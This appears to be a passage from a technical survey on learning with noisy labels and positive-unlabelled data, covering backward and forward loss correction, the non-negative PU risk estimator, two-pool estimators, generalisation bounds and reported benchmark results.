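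The rows with 20 per cent flips are more informative about overfitting. The right answer is still the most common label for each class, so ignoring the noise does little harm, and backward correction does *worse* than no correction, by almost ten points on CIFAR-100. The unbounded loss is a more likely cause than the matrix inversion, which Patrini and colleagues suspected. Cross-entropy, like the logistic loss, has no upper limit, so a flexible network can push the corrected loss down without end. Patrini and colleagues suggested mixing $T$ with the identity matrix before inverting it, but $T$ is already easy to invert at these rates. For cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, for instance, the amplification factor is only $5/3$. They ran each CIFAR experiment only once, so small differences in the table mean little, but backward correction does worse than forward correction in every CIFAR row with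 flips.

Later authors took the second view. According to *SIGUA* (2018), backward correction leads to negative risks in flexible models and then to overfitting. The paper also describes a non-negative version of the correction. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, left backward correction out of their main analysis because its loss is unbounded below and prone to collapse.

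Estimating $T$ is also difficult. Patrini and colleagues trained a network on the noisy labels and used its outputs for the images it assigned most confidently to each class. Using estimated rates instead of the true ones reduced the accuracy of forward correction from 87.6 to 77.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 with 60 per cent flips, and from 68.4 to 15.9 per cent on CIFAR-100. Correction helped only slightly on Clothing1M, a set of a million web images of clothes with naturally wrong labels. Accuracy was 68.9 per cent without correction, 69.1 with backward correction and 69.8 with forward correction. A network trained on only 50,000 clean images scored 75.2.

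### Why forward correction still overfits

Feng and colleagues gave forward correction the exact matrix $T$ to test whether poor estimates of it explained the disappointing results of noise correction, as researchers had mostly believed for years. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 still peaked early and then, over long training, fell to the level of a network trained without correction.

The explanation is again that the classifier memorises its training set. If each training input has one noisy label and the network can fit each point separately, the forward loss at a point is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the class most likely to have produced the observed label. Under symmetric noise, that class is the observed label itself, as long as the true class is still the most likely label. The network therefore ends up with the same predictions with or without forward correction.

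*Label Noise* (Toner and Storkey, 2023) quantifies this for two separable classes with a 40 per cent flip rate. A perfect classifier has an average forward loss of 0.673 on noisy labels, while one that memorises them reaches $-\ln0.6=0.511$. A classifier that always gives each class a probability of one half has a loss of $\ln2=0.693$. Memorising therefore lowers the loss by 0.162, about eight times the 0.020 difference between the perfect classifier and the one that always predicts one half. Forward correction avoids stretching the loss, but it shrinks the difference in loss between good and bad classifiers.

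The early peak occurs because false labels do little damage at first under forward correction. Suppose 40 per cent of labels are flipped, and a network that has learned the general pattern gives a false observed label a probability of only 0.05. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score for that label upwards with a gradient of 0.95. Under forward correction the gradient is about 0.02, because the loss accounts for the chance that the label was flipped. This smaller gradient still pushes the score upwards, so the damage builds up over long training.

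To limit overfitting, Toner and Storkey compute the loss $B$ that a perfect classifier would have on the noisy labels (0.673 in the example), then train the model to minimise the absolute difference between each batch's average loss and $B$. If the loss falls below $B$, gradient descent raises it again. On CIFAR-10, this improved the accuracy of forward correction from 84.7 to 86.7 per cent with 20 per cent of labels flipped, and from 75.1 to 82.2 per cent with 40 per cent flipped. The method requires knowing the flip rate and assumes that the true classes barely overlap, which Toner and Storkey doubt is true of medical data.

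Stopping early also helps. In *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks for 200 epochs (passes through the data) with the exact $T$ and compared the final results with those at a stopping point they chose using 1,000 clean images.

| Data and noise | Full training | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 89.1 | 90.0 |
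| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 68.4 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 54.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 24.9 | 27.8 |

Late training does harm, but much less than the full collapse that Feng and colleagues describe, so the amount of harm must depend a good deal on how the network is trained and for how long. Zhang and colleagues then added a term that pushes the network towards the class most likely to be correct when a label is doubtful, and pushes harder when that class is much more likely than the next. With this term and no early stopping, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 80 per cent noise rose by 7.0 points.

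The remedy that follows most directly from the Rademacher bound is a smaller hypothesis class. Feng and colleagues froze a network that had learned image features without labels and trained only a linear classifier on top, using forward correction and Mixup (training on blends of pairs of images). On CIFAR-10 with 90 per cent symmetric noise, this scored 82.5 per cent, against 42.9 for forward correction in a full network and 52.2 for Mixup alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the features and the restricted class. However, restricting the class also increases approximation error. With 40 per cent asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the linear classifier scored 80.2 per cent and the full network 87.2. On Clothing1M, the linear classifier scored 61.9 per cent, below the 69.0 of a full network with no correction.

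## Positive examples and unlabelled examples

A clinic may have records of patients with a confirmed illness and a much larger archive of untested patients, some ill and some healthy, but no records of patients confirmed to be healthy. Training a classifier on data like this is called *positive-unlabelled* (PU) learning.

### An unbiased estimate without negative examples

Let $\pi$ be the class prior, here the fraction of all patients who are ill. Assume that the $n_+$ confirmed cases are a random sample of ill patients, that the $n_u$ unlabelled records are a random sample of all patients, and that the learner knows $\pi$. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of ill and healthy patients, the whole population is a mixture of the two:

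$$p(x)=\pi p_+(x)+(1-\pi)p_-(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad (1-\pi)p_-(x)=p(x)-\pi p_+(x).$$

The risk is $\pi$ times the average loss on positives plus $1-\pi$ times the average loss on negatives. Only the loss on negatives is out of reach. Multiplying the identity by $\ell(-1,f(x))$ and integrating over $x$ gives

$$(1-\pi)R_n^-(f)=R_u^-(f)-\pi R_p^-(f).$$

The subscript gives the group over which we average (negative, unlabelled or positive), and the superscript gives the label that the loss assumes. Replacing each expectation with a sample average, we get the unbiased estimator

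$$\hat R_{pu}(f)=\pi\hat R_p^+(f)-\pi\hat R_p^-(f)+\hat R_u^-(f).$$

The last term treats everyone in the archive as healthy, so it penalises the classifier for detecting the ill patients among them. The middle term estimates that penalty from the confirmed cases and subtracts it. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) traces the estimator to two papers by du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama from 2014 and 2015.

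Two kinds of loss make it simpler. If the losses under the two labels add up to 1, as they do for the zero–one, ramp and sigmoid losses, then $\hat R_p^-=1-\hat R_p^+$ and

$$\hat R_{pu}(f)=2\pi\hat R_p^+(f)+\hat R_u^-(f)-\pi .$$

Minimising this is the same as ordinary classification of confirmed cases against the archive, with a weight of $2\pi$ on the confirmed cases. No convex loss has this property. With the logistic loss, the two terms for positives reduce to $-\pi$ times their average score. The estimate is then convex for a linear model but has no lower limit for a flexible one, as with flipped labels.

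### When unlabelled data should beat negative labels

PU learning sometimes gives better classifiers than ordinary supervised learning from positives and negatives. In *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016) used Rademacher bounds to work out when this should happen.

Their proof assumes a loss whose values under the two labels add up to 1, so the estimator contains only two averages. Symmetrisation and contraction bound the uniform deviation of each average, as they did for flipped labels, and each bound gets half of the allowed failure probability $\delta$. The deviation for positives counts $2\pi$ times because of its weight in the estimator. Doubling the sum gives a bound on the estimation error of the minimiser $\hat f_{pu}$, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

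$$R(\hat f_{pu})-R(f^*)\le 4L\,\big[2\pi\,\mathfrak R_{n_+}(\mathcal F)+\mathfrak R_{n_u}(\mathcal F)\big]+\kappa\left(\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{n_+}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the largest slope of the loss and $\kappa=\sqrt{2\ln(4/\delta)}$. Each complexity refers to a sample of the stated size from the matching distribution. For supervised learning with the same positives and $n_-$ negatives, the same argument gives

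$$R(\hat f_{pn})-R(f^*)\le 4L\,\big[\pi\,\mathfrak R_{n_+}(\mathcal F)+(1-\pi)\,\mathfrak R_{n_-}(\mathcal F)\big]+\kappa\left(\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{n_+}}+\frac{1-\pi}{\sqrt{n_-}}\right).$$

Now suppose that the complexity of the class is at most $C/\sqrt n$ for every sample size $n$, as it is for linear functions with bounded norms. Both bounds then share the factor $4LC+\kappa$. It multiplies $2\pi/\sqrt{n_+}+1/\sqrt{n_u}$ for PU learning and $\pi/\sqrt{n_+}+(1-\pi)/\sqrt{n_-}$ for supervised learning. Subtracting $\pi/\sqrt{n_+}$ from both, we find that PU learning has the smaller bound exactly when

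$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{n_+}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}}<\frac{1-\pi}{\sqrt{n_-}} .$$

With $\pi=0.5$, 100 positives, 59,900 unlabelled examples and 50 negatives, the left side is $0.050+0.004=0.054$ and the right side is 0.071, so the condition favours PU learning. With 86 or more negatives, it would favour supervised learning.

A method with a smaller upper bound can still have a larger error. For the ramp loss and linear functions with $C=1$, the common factor is about 5 at 95 per cent confidence, so the bounds are about 0.52 for PU learning and 0.60 for supervised learning. Both bounds would still hold if the actual estimation errors were 0.10 for PU learning and 0.05 for supervised learning. Niu and colleagues argue that the difference between the bounds reflects a real difference between the methods, because both bounds come from the same proof. This is reasonable if the proof is about equally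 loose for both methods, but nothing guarantees that it is.

Their experiments support the condition for simple models. They drew points from two overlapping clouds in the plane and trained linear classifiers with 45 positives, 5 negatives, $\pi=0.5$ and between 5 and 200 unlabelled points. Under the condition, the error curves should cross at 45 unlabelled points, and the measured curves crossed close to there. Theory and experiment also agreed well for kernel models on nine benchmark datasets.

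The assumption about complexity matters more for flexible models. If a class can memorise any sample, its complexity stays at some constant $c$ however large the sample is. The capacity terms are then $4Lc(1+2\pi)$ for PU learning and $4Lc$ for supervised learning. At $\pi=0.5$ the PU term is twice the supervised term, however much unlabelled data there is. Niu and colleagues say their assumption also covers neural networks. This is true if the weights have a fixed limit, but $C$ can be so large that the bound is uninformative at realistic sample sizes.

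### Memorising a hundred positives

With the same sample sizes, the estimator fails for a rule that classifies the 100 labelled positives as positive and everything else as negative. With zero–one loss and $\pi=0.5$, the estimates are as follows.

| Rule | $\hat R_p^+$ | $\hat R_p^-$ | $\hat R_u^-$ | Estimated risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything negative | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
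| Perfect classifier | 0 | 1 | about 0.5 | about 0 | 0 |
| Memorise the 100 positives | 0 | 1 | 0 | $-0.5$ | about 0.5 |

The memorising rule differs from "call everything negative" on only 100 points, but its estimated risk is 1.0 lower. Each labelled positive contributes up to 0.01 to this drop, about 600 times the weight of an unlabelled example. The true risk hardly changes, because the rule misses almost every new positive. ERM over a class containing all three rules returns the memorising one.

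Kiryo and colleagues observed this kind of failure when separating even digits from odd ones on MNIST. They used the sample sizes above, with 100 labelled even digits and either 50 labelled odd digits for supervised learning or 59,900 unlabelled images for PU learning. The condition of Niu and colleagues depends only on $\pi$ and the sample sizes, so it favours PU learning here for any model. With a linear model, PU learning did give the lower test risk.

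They then trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It has about 78,600 parameters, more than 500 times the number of labelled images. The estimated risk of PU learning fell faster than the supervised training risk and went below zero. On test images, PU learning did better than supervised learning at first and worse by the end. The supervised network was just as flexible and had only 150 training images, but its test risk kept falling, so flexibility alone doesn't explain why PU learning ended up worse. Once the supervised network fits its labels, its training risk can hardly fall further, while the PU estimate keeps falling as the network separates the labelled positives from similar unlabelled images.

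The effect also occurs without neural networks or gradient descent. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning using Random Forests via Recursive Greedy Risk Minimization*, Wilton, Koay and colleagues (2022) trained random forests, in which many decision trees vote on each answer. They labelled 1,000 even digits and used all 60,000 training images as the unlabelled pool. With the unbiased estimator and quadratic loss, the forest had an estimated risk of $-0.47$ on the training data and an error of 0.49 on test data.

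These are almost exactly the values for pure memorisation. About 49 per cent of the digits are even, and the labelled ones make up a sixtieth of the pool, so the memorising rule has an estimated risk of $-0.49+0.017\approx-0.47$. It classifies every new image as odd and is wrong 49 per cent of the time. The forest's test accuracy of 50.7 per cent and F-score of zero confirm that it did the same. On CIFAR-10, where 40 per cent of images are positive, the same calculation gives an estimated risk of $-0.38$ and a test error of 0.40, and Wilton and colleagues measured both values.

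This happens because of how the trees are built. A tree keeps splitting the data into smaller groups and gives one answer in each final group, or leaf. To estimate how much of a leaf is negative, the unbiased estimator subtracts the weight of its labelled positives from the weight of its unlabelled examples. In the MNIST experiment, one labelled positive outweighs about 29 unlabelled images, so the estimate is already below zero for a leaf with one labelled positive and ten unlabelled images. Under quadratic loss, splitting off the unlabelled images lowers the estimate further. The tree keeps splitting until the labelled positive is alone in a leaf that almost no new image will reach.

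### The non-negative correction

The difference $R_u^--\pi R_p^-$ equals $(1-\pi)R_n^-$, a weighted average of non-negative losses, so it can't be negative. Its estimate, $r=\hat R_u^--\pi\hat R_p^-$, can be, and for the memorising rule it is $-0.5$. Kiryo and colleagues replace negative values of $r$ with zero:

$$\tilde R_{pu}(f)=\pi\hat R_p^+(f)+\max\{0,r\}.$$

This is the *non-negative correction*. Other corrections replace the maximum with a different function, such as the absolute value.

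The corrected estimate is never lower than the unbiased one, so for a fixed classifier it is biased upwards. The bias is small if the classifier makes a fair number of false alarms, because the difference is then rarely negative. Suppose that $(1-\pi)R_n^-(f)\ge\alpha>0$ and that losses lie between 0 and $M$. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability of a negative difference by

$$\Delta=\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\alpha^2/M^2}{\pi^2/n_++1/n_u}\right),$$

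and the bias is at most $\pi M\Delta$. (Kiryo and colleagues state the assumption as $R_n^-\ge\alpha$, but their proof needs the factor $1-\pi$.) With the sample sizes above and zero–one loss, a classifier that mistakes a fifth of negatives for positives has $\alpha=0.1$ and $\Delta\approx0.0004$. For a better classifier that mistakes only 4 per cent of them, $\alpha=0.02$ and $\Delta\approx0.73$, so the inequality hardly limits the bias beyond the obvious maximum.

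The correction biases the risk estimate, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that it reduces the estimate's mean squared error for a fixed classifier, provided that the loss's values for the two labels add up to 1 and the unlabelled pool is large enough. The correction can therefore also help when evaluating a trained classifier on held-out data.

Training a network requires one more rule. Networks learn from small batches, so the algorithm calculates $r$ for each batch. If $r\ge0$, it takes an ordinary gradient step to lower the whole unbiased estimate. If $r<0$, it leaves out the loss $\hat R_p^+$ and takes a step in the direction that *raises* $r$:

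$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\gamma\eta\,\nabla_\theta r .$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can shrink the reversed step. The algorithm can also tolerate slightly negative values of $r$, since a single batch is a noisy sample, but the main experiments used no tolerance and $\gamma=1$.

Where $r$ is negative, the maximum is flat at zero, so plain gradient descent on the corrected estimate would get no gradient from that part and would keep fitting the labelled positives. The reversed step, which does not come from minimising the corrected estimate, lowers the scores of labelled positives and raises those of unlabelled examples, undoing some of the memorisation. Using batches also makes the correction stricter, because some batches can have a negative $r$ when the full sample does not.

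### A bound of the same order

Kiryo and colleagues prove that the exact minimiser $\tilde f$ of the corrected estimate satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\tilde f)-R(f^*)\le16\pi L\,\mathfrak R_{n_+}(\mathcal F)+8L\,\mathfrak R_{n_u}(\mathcal F)+2M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}\left(\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{n_+}}+\frac1{\sqrt{n_u}}\right)+2\pi M\Delta .$$

The scores and losses must be bounded and the loss must have slope at most $L$. The class must contain $-f$ whenever it contains $f$. The lower limit $\alpha$ must also hold for *every* classifier in the class, including the memorising ones.

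The complexity terms in this bound are twice as large as those in the bound for the unbiased estimator, and there is an extra term for bias. The doubling comes from the proof. Because of the maximum, the corrected estimate is no longer a plain average over examples. The proof handles this with the inequality $|\max\{0,z\}-\max\{0,z'\}|\le|z-z'|$, but this step requires a version of Rademacher complexity with an absolute value inside the supremum, for which contraction introduces a factor of 2. Kiryo and colleagues say that the difference between the two bounds is mainly a matter of technique and doesn't reflect how the two minimisers differ.

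The bias term is a more serious problem. The sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{yt})$, is never exactly zero, so a limit on the scores guarantees a positive $\alpha$. But if scores can reach 10, the loss can be as low as 0.000045. With $\pi=0.5$, the exponent in $\Delta$ then reaches $-1$ only at about 240 million labelled positives, even with an unlimited unlabelled pool. Below that number, $\Delta$ stays between about 0.37 and 1, and at realistic sample sizes the last term of the bound is close to 1. The theorem is correct, but its bound is too loose to be useful for a class that contains memorising classifiers.

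If $\alpha$ is fixed and the complexity of the class falls like $1/\sqrt n$, both bounds shrink at the rate $\pi/\sqrt{n_+}+1/\sqrt{n_u}$. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the corrected estimator to do better.

### What the correction achieved in experiments

Kiryo and colleagues trained deep networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, 20News (newsgroup posts) and epsilon, a benchmark with 400,000 training examples. Each PU learner got 1,000 labelled positives and the entire training set as its unlabelled pool. The unbiased estimator overfitted badly on all four datasets, and the corrected one did not.

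The corrected estimator also beat supervised learning on three of the datasets and roughly matched it on 20News. However, the supervised learner had only 250 to 560 negatives, depending on the dataset. Kiryo and colleagues chose these numbers so that $(1-\pi)/\sqrt{n_-}$ was exactly twice $\pi/\sqrt{n_+}$, which makes Niu and colleagues' condition favour PU learning whenever the unlabelled pool is large enough. The comparison shows that PU learning can outperform supervised learning when negatives are scarce.

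Wilton and colleagues repeated the comparison for networks on seven datasets and extended it to forests, which used quadratic loss. The figures below are test accuracies in per cent, with 1,000 labelled positives.

| Data | Network, unbiased | Network, non-negative | Forest, unbiased | Forest, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 56.0 | 93.1 | 50.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7 | 81.9 | 60.0 | 79.7 |
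| 20News | 45.0 | 74.1 | 43.6 | 83.3 |
| epsilon | 61.8 | 73.8 | 50.0 | 57.4 |
| Forest cover | 72.4 | 71.6 | 48.7 | 76.5 |
| Mushrooms | 98.1 | 99.0 | 60.7 | 99.7 |
| Network intrusions | 76.6 | 76.6 | 47.2 | 82.2 |

The correction made little difference to the networks on the last three datasets, so a flexible model doesn't always overfit badly with the unbiased estimator. The forests improved with the correction on every dataset.

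The clinic would rarely know $\pi$ exactly. Kiryo and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong value by giving the learner values between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true class prior. On MNIST the true value worked best, and values that were too low did more harm than values that were too high. On epsilon and 20News, the lowest test risk came from a value 10 per cent too high, and on CIFAR-10 from one 20 per cent too high. They attribute this to the reversed step, which acts more often because a higher assumed prior makes the difference $r$ negative more often. On these three datasets, the higher prior improved the classifier even though it made the risk estimate less accurate, so accurate risk estimation is probably not the main benefit of the correction.

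### Why the correction works

Kiryo and colleagues explain the gain by the fact that the corrected estimate can no longer go below zero. That can't be the whole explanation. The rule that memorises 100 positives has a corrected estimate of

$$0.5\times0+\max\{0,\ 0-0.5\times1\}=0,$$

which is the lowest possible value. The perfect classifier scores about 0 as well. In roughly half of all samples, the pool happens to contain slightly more than its expected share of positives, and the perfect classifier then scores slightly above 0. ERM with the corrected estimate would prefer the memorising rule in those samples and might choose either rule in the others. The correction removes the large reward for memorising, but it leaves memorising among the best options.

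The corrected estimate has bad minimisers and its bound is no better, so the gain must come partly from the path that training takes. The bound describes the exact minimiser and does not depend on the training algorithm.

For networks, $r$ explains part of the mechanism. Suppose the network classifies all the labelled positives correctly and classifies a fraction $q$ of the pool as positive. With zero–one loss, $r=q-\pi$. Ordinary steps reduce $q$, and once $q$ falls below $\pi$, the reversed steps increase it. Training therefore keeps $q$ near $\pi$, the correct proportion of positives, and away from 0, its value under the memorising rule.

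A network can predict the right proportion of positives without identifying the right examples. It could classify the labelled positives correctly, call an arbitrary half of the remaining pool positive, and have a corrected estimate of about 0 and a true error of 0.5. This doesn't happen, and the reason must be what networks learn first. In the MNIST experiment, even the unbiased estimator gave good test results early in training, so the network had found a useful pattern before it began to memorise. The correction seems to keep the network close to that pattern.

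Forests give a separate check because they are trained without gradients. The forest version applies the maximum in each leaf. A tree that isolates every labelled positive scores zero by this measure too. But Wilton and colleagues stop splitting a leaf once its value reaches zero, which happens as soon as the labelled positives outweigh the unlabelled examples. The leaf with one labelled positive and ten neighbours is therefore not split, and the tree classifies all of them as positive. It also classifies new images that resemble them as positive.

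Most of the unbiased version's extra test error on MNIST came from splitting too far. Under quadratic loss, it continues until the positives are alone, and its error was 0.49, against 0.04 for the non-negative version. Under logistic loss, even the unbiased version stops splitting once the positives outweigh the unlabelled examples, and the errors were 0.11 and 0.06. On the network intrusion data, also with logistic loss, the unbiased forest was slightly more accurate than the non-negative one, at 83.9 per cent against 81.5.

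### Choosing when to stop

If the training path matters this much, choosing a good stopping point might help as much as the correction. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*. They compared 17 methods and found that none performed best on every dataset and measure.

They chose settings and checkpoints, the saved versions of a model during training, without using any negative labels. Their measure on held-out data is $2\pi$ times the share of positives that the model classifies as positive, plus the share of the unlabelled pool that it classifies as negative. On average this equals the accuracy plus $\pi$, so it is the unbiased estimator with zero–one loss in another form. This estimator fails in training, but it works here because the network hasn't fitted the held-out examples and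 the learner uses them only to choose among a limited number of candidates.

Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in many earlier experiments. The unbiased estimator assumes that the unlabelled pool is a random sample of the whole population. In practice, researchers often start with a single sample, label some of its positives and *remove* them from the pool. If they label a fraction $c$ of the positives, the share of positives left in the pool is

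$$\bar\pi=\frac{(1-c)\pi}{1-c\pi}.$$

With $\pi=0.5$ and $c=0.4$, the pool is only 37.5 per cent positive. The estimator still subtracts a contribution for 50 per cent, so even a perfect classifier has an expected estimate of $0.375-0.5=-0.125$. This negative value comes from bias, not overfitting. More labelled positives make the mismatch worse, and accuracy in the experiments fell as the number of labels rose.

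The remedy is to put the labelled positives back into the pool when calculating $\hat R_u^-$. Wang and colleagues prove that the complexity terms of the bound are then $(8-4c)\pi L\,\mathfrak R_{n_+}$ and $(4-4c\pi)L\,\mathfrak R_{n_u}$. If every positive has a label, $c=1$ and these terms match those for supervised learning, because every unlabelled example is negative.

The table gives test accuracies in per cent, with checkpoints chosen by the measure above. ImageNette is a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. The two tasks for each dataset divide its classes into positive and negative in different ways.

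| Data | Unbiased, positives removed | Non-negative, positives removed | Unbiased, positives returned | Non-negative, positives returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, task 1 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-10, task 2 | 66.2 | 74.3 | 77.2 | 77.7 |
| ImageNette, task 1 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| ImageNette, task 2 | 60.4 | 69.8 | 72.6 | 74.4 |

With the biased pool, the non-negative correction improved accuracy by between 2 and 9 points. Once the positives were back in the pool, it changed accuracy by between $-0.4$ and 1.9 points. Some of the correction's apparent advantage in such experiments therefore came from a bias in the data. This doesn't undermine the original results of Kiryo and colleagues, who kept the labelled positives in the pool for their main experiments and still saw the unbiased estimator overfit. But they tracked the test risk throughout training, while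 Wang and colleagues tested the best checkpoint. Together, the two results suggest that the unbiased estimator produces good classifiers partway through training and worse ones later, and that selecting a checkpoint on held-out data can recover most of the accuracy the correction would have preserved.

### Remaining weaknesses

Negative risk estimates also appear in related problems. *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) studies data in which annotators say whether the true class belongs to a random subset of classes. Its unbiased estimator is a weighted difference of two averages, and the paper describes such estimators as "statistically correct yet empirically unstable".

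Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ESA*, argue that preventing negative values does not fully stop overfitting when there are several positive classes, because a model can still reduce its loss by moving the boundary between classes into a region where the loss is low, even if this misclassifies nearby examples. Their method leaves out training examples whose loss terms have already fallen below a threshold, so fitting them more confidently does not reduce the loss further. On a task with three positive classes of handwritten Japanese characters, it reached 94.2 per cent accuracy, against 89.1 for the best earlier method. On MNIST, the scores were 99.3 and 98.0.

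In their unified framework for weak supervision, Zhang and colleagues call non-negative corrections "ad-hoc truncation" and replace them with a different training loss. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still uses a non-negative estimator, but a new one designed for data where positives are rare and some of them are hard to tell from negatives.

A different criticism is that the risk estimator is no longer the main obstacle. *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) concludes that the primary bottleneck is learning features that separate the classes. In its two-dimensional plots of the image features that networks learn on CIFAR-10, positives and negatives overlap heavily for the non-negative method and four others, but much less for a network trained with full labels. Such plots distort distances, so they are weak evidence. But the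 conclusion fits the results for flipped labels, where a linear classifier on features learned without labels did far better than a full network under heavy symmetric noise.

*No Data Is Not No Risk* (2026) uses the non-negative estimator to predict misconduct by companies. Of 297,642 companies in a database compiled by human analysts, 22,990 have a recorded incident and the other 274,652 are treated as unlabelled. The method assumes that the recorded cases are representative of all misconduct, including unreported cases. The class prior comes from a broader proprietary dataset, which suggests that at least 12 per cent of companies are positive. If 12 per cent is the share among all the companies, only about 4.6 per cent of the unlabelled pool is positive. Using 12 per cent in the standard formula would then subtract too much, unless the labelled companies were returned to the pool.

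## Two unlabelled pools with different class proportions

Positive-unlabelled learning needs some confirmed cases, but a learner can do without them if it has two unlabelled pools with different, known shares of positives. Suppose a hospital and a general practice both hold records of untested patients, and surveys show that 60 per cent of the hospital's patients and 40 per cent of the practice's are ill. If ill patients' records follow the same distribution in both places, and so do healthy patients' records, the two pools and these percentages are enough to estimate any classifier's risk without bias. *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proved this, and also proved that one pool is not enough.

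### Why one pool is not enough

Let $\pi$ be the share of positives in the population where the classifier will be used, and $\theta$ the share in one pool. An estimator like the earlier ones would average a corrected loss $u\,\ell(+1,f(x))+v\,\ell(-1,f(x))$ over the pool, with constants $u$ and $v$ that work for every classifier.

Under zero–one loss, three classifiers rule this out. Calling everyone positive has a risk of $1-\pi$ and a corrected loss of $v$ on every record, so $v=1-\pi$. Calling everyone negative gives $u=\pi$ in the same way. If the classes don't overlap, there is also a perfect classifier with a risk of zero. Its average corrected loss in the pool is

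$$\theta v+(1-\theta)u=\theta(1-\pi)+(1-\theta)\pi .$$

Neither term can be negative, and both are zero only if the population contains a single class. No suitable constants exist. The result affects validation as well as training, because a learner with one pool cannot use such an estimator to check a classifier it obtained another way, such as by clustering.

### Solving for the two classes

With a second pool, whose share of positives is $\theta'<\theta$, the learner has two equations:

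$$p_1=\theta p_++(1-\theta)p_-,\qquad p_2=\theta'p_++(1-\theta')p_- .$$

Multiply the first by $1-\theta'$, the second by $1-\theta$, and subtract. The terms in $p_-$ cancel and leave $(\theta-\theta')p_+$. Eliminating $p_+$ instead gives $\theta p_2-\theta'p_1=(\theta-\theta')p_-$. Substituting both results into the risk gives

$$R(f)=\underbrace{aR_1^+(f)-cR_2^+(f)}_{\pi R_p^+(f)}+\underbrace{dR_2^-(f)-bR_1^-(f)}_{(1-\pi)R_n^-(f)},$$

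$$a=\frac{(1-\theta')\pi}{\theta-\theta'},\quad b=\frac{\theta'(1-\pi)}{\theta-\theta'},\quad c=\frac{(1-\theta)\pi}{\theta-\theta'},\quad d=\frac{\theta(1-\pi)}{\theta-\theta'} .$$

Here $R_1^+$ is the average loss over the first pool with every record labelled positive, and the other symbols follow the same pattern. Replacing each with a sample average gives the unbiased estimator. It reduces to ordinary supervised learning when $\theta=1$ and $\theta'=0$, and to the positive-unlabelled estimator when $\theta=1$ and $\theta'=\pi$. The estimator requires $\theta$, $\theta'$ and $\pi$, which can't be estimated from the pools without further assumptions.

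With balanced test classes, the four coefficients add up to $1/(\theta-\theta')$. (The same is true for any $\pi$ if $\theta+\theta'=1$.)

| Shares of positives | $a$ and $d$ | $b$ and $c$ | Sum | Estimated risk of separating the pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.67 | $-0.33$ |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 2.5 | $-0.75$ |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 | 5 | $-2$ |

The last column is for a rule that has memorised which pool each training record came from and labels the first pool positive and the second negative. Under zero–one loss, its estimated risk is $-(b+c)$, while the expected estimate for a perfect classifier is zero in every row.

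These sums match the amplification factors for flipped labels. Labelling the hospital's records "ill" and the practice's "healthy" makes 40 per cent of the labels wrong, and a flip rate of 0.4 also gives a factor of 5. But the flipped-label formula assumes that the two pools together resemble the population. When Lu and colleagues moved the shares closer together or made the pools unequal in size, the flipped-label method of Natarajan and colleagues lost much more accuracy on MNIST than the two-pool estimator.

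### What the coefficients multiply in the bound

The two-pool estimator can also overfit badly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*, wrapped each bracket of the estimator in a correction function $h$ that leaves non-negative values alone and replaces negative ones with something non-negative. For pools of $n_1$ and $n_2$ records, the minimiser $\tilde f$ of the corrected estimate satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

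$$\begin{aligned}R(\tilde f)-R(f^*)\le\;&8L_hL\big[(a+b)\,\mathfrak R_{n_1}(\mathcal F)+(c+d)\,\mathfrak R_{n_2}(\mathcal F)\big]\\&+2L_hM\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{c+d}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)\\&+2(L_h+1)(a+b+c+d)M\Delta .\end{aligned}$$

$L$ is the largest slope of the loss, $L_h$ is the largest slope of the correction function, and $M$ is the largest loss. The first line measures capacity, and the second measures sampling noise. In both, $a+b$ multiplies the term for the first pool and $c+d$ multiplies the term for the second. With balanced test classes, each sum equals $1/(2(\theta-\theta'))$. Moving from shares of 0.8 and 0.2 to shares of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore triples both lines. If complexity falls like $1/\sqrt n$, a learner would need nine times as many records to offset this.

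For linear functions with $\mathfrak R_n\le1/\sqrt n$, ramp loss, 30,000 records in each pool and 95 per cent confidence, the first two lines add up to 0.06, 0.09 and 0.19 for the three pairs of shares. For the class of all functions between $-1$ and 1, whose complexity is 1, the capacity line alone is 6.7, 10 and 20, all far above any possible ramp risk. Lu and colleagues also derive a form of the bound for deep networks with limited weights.

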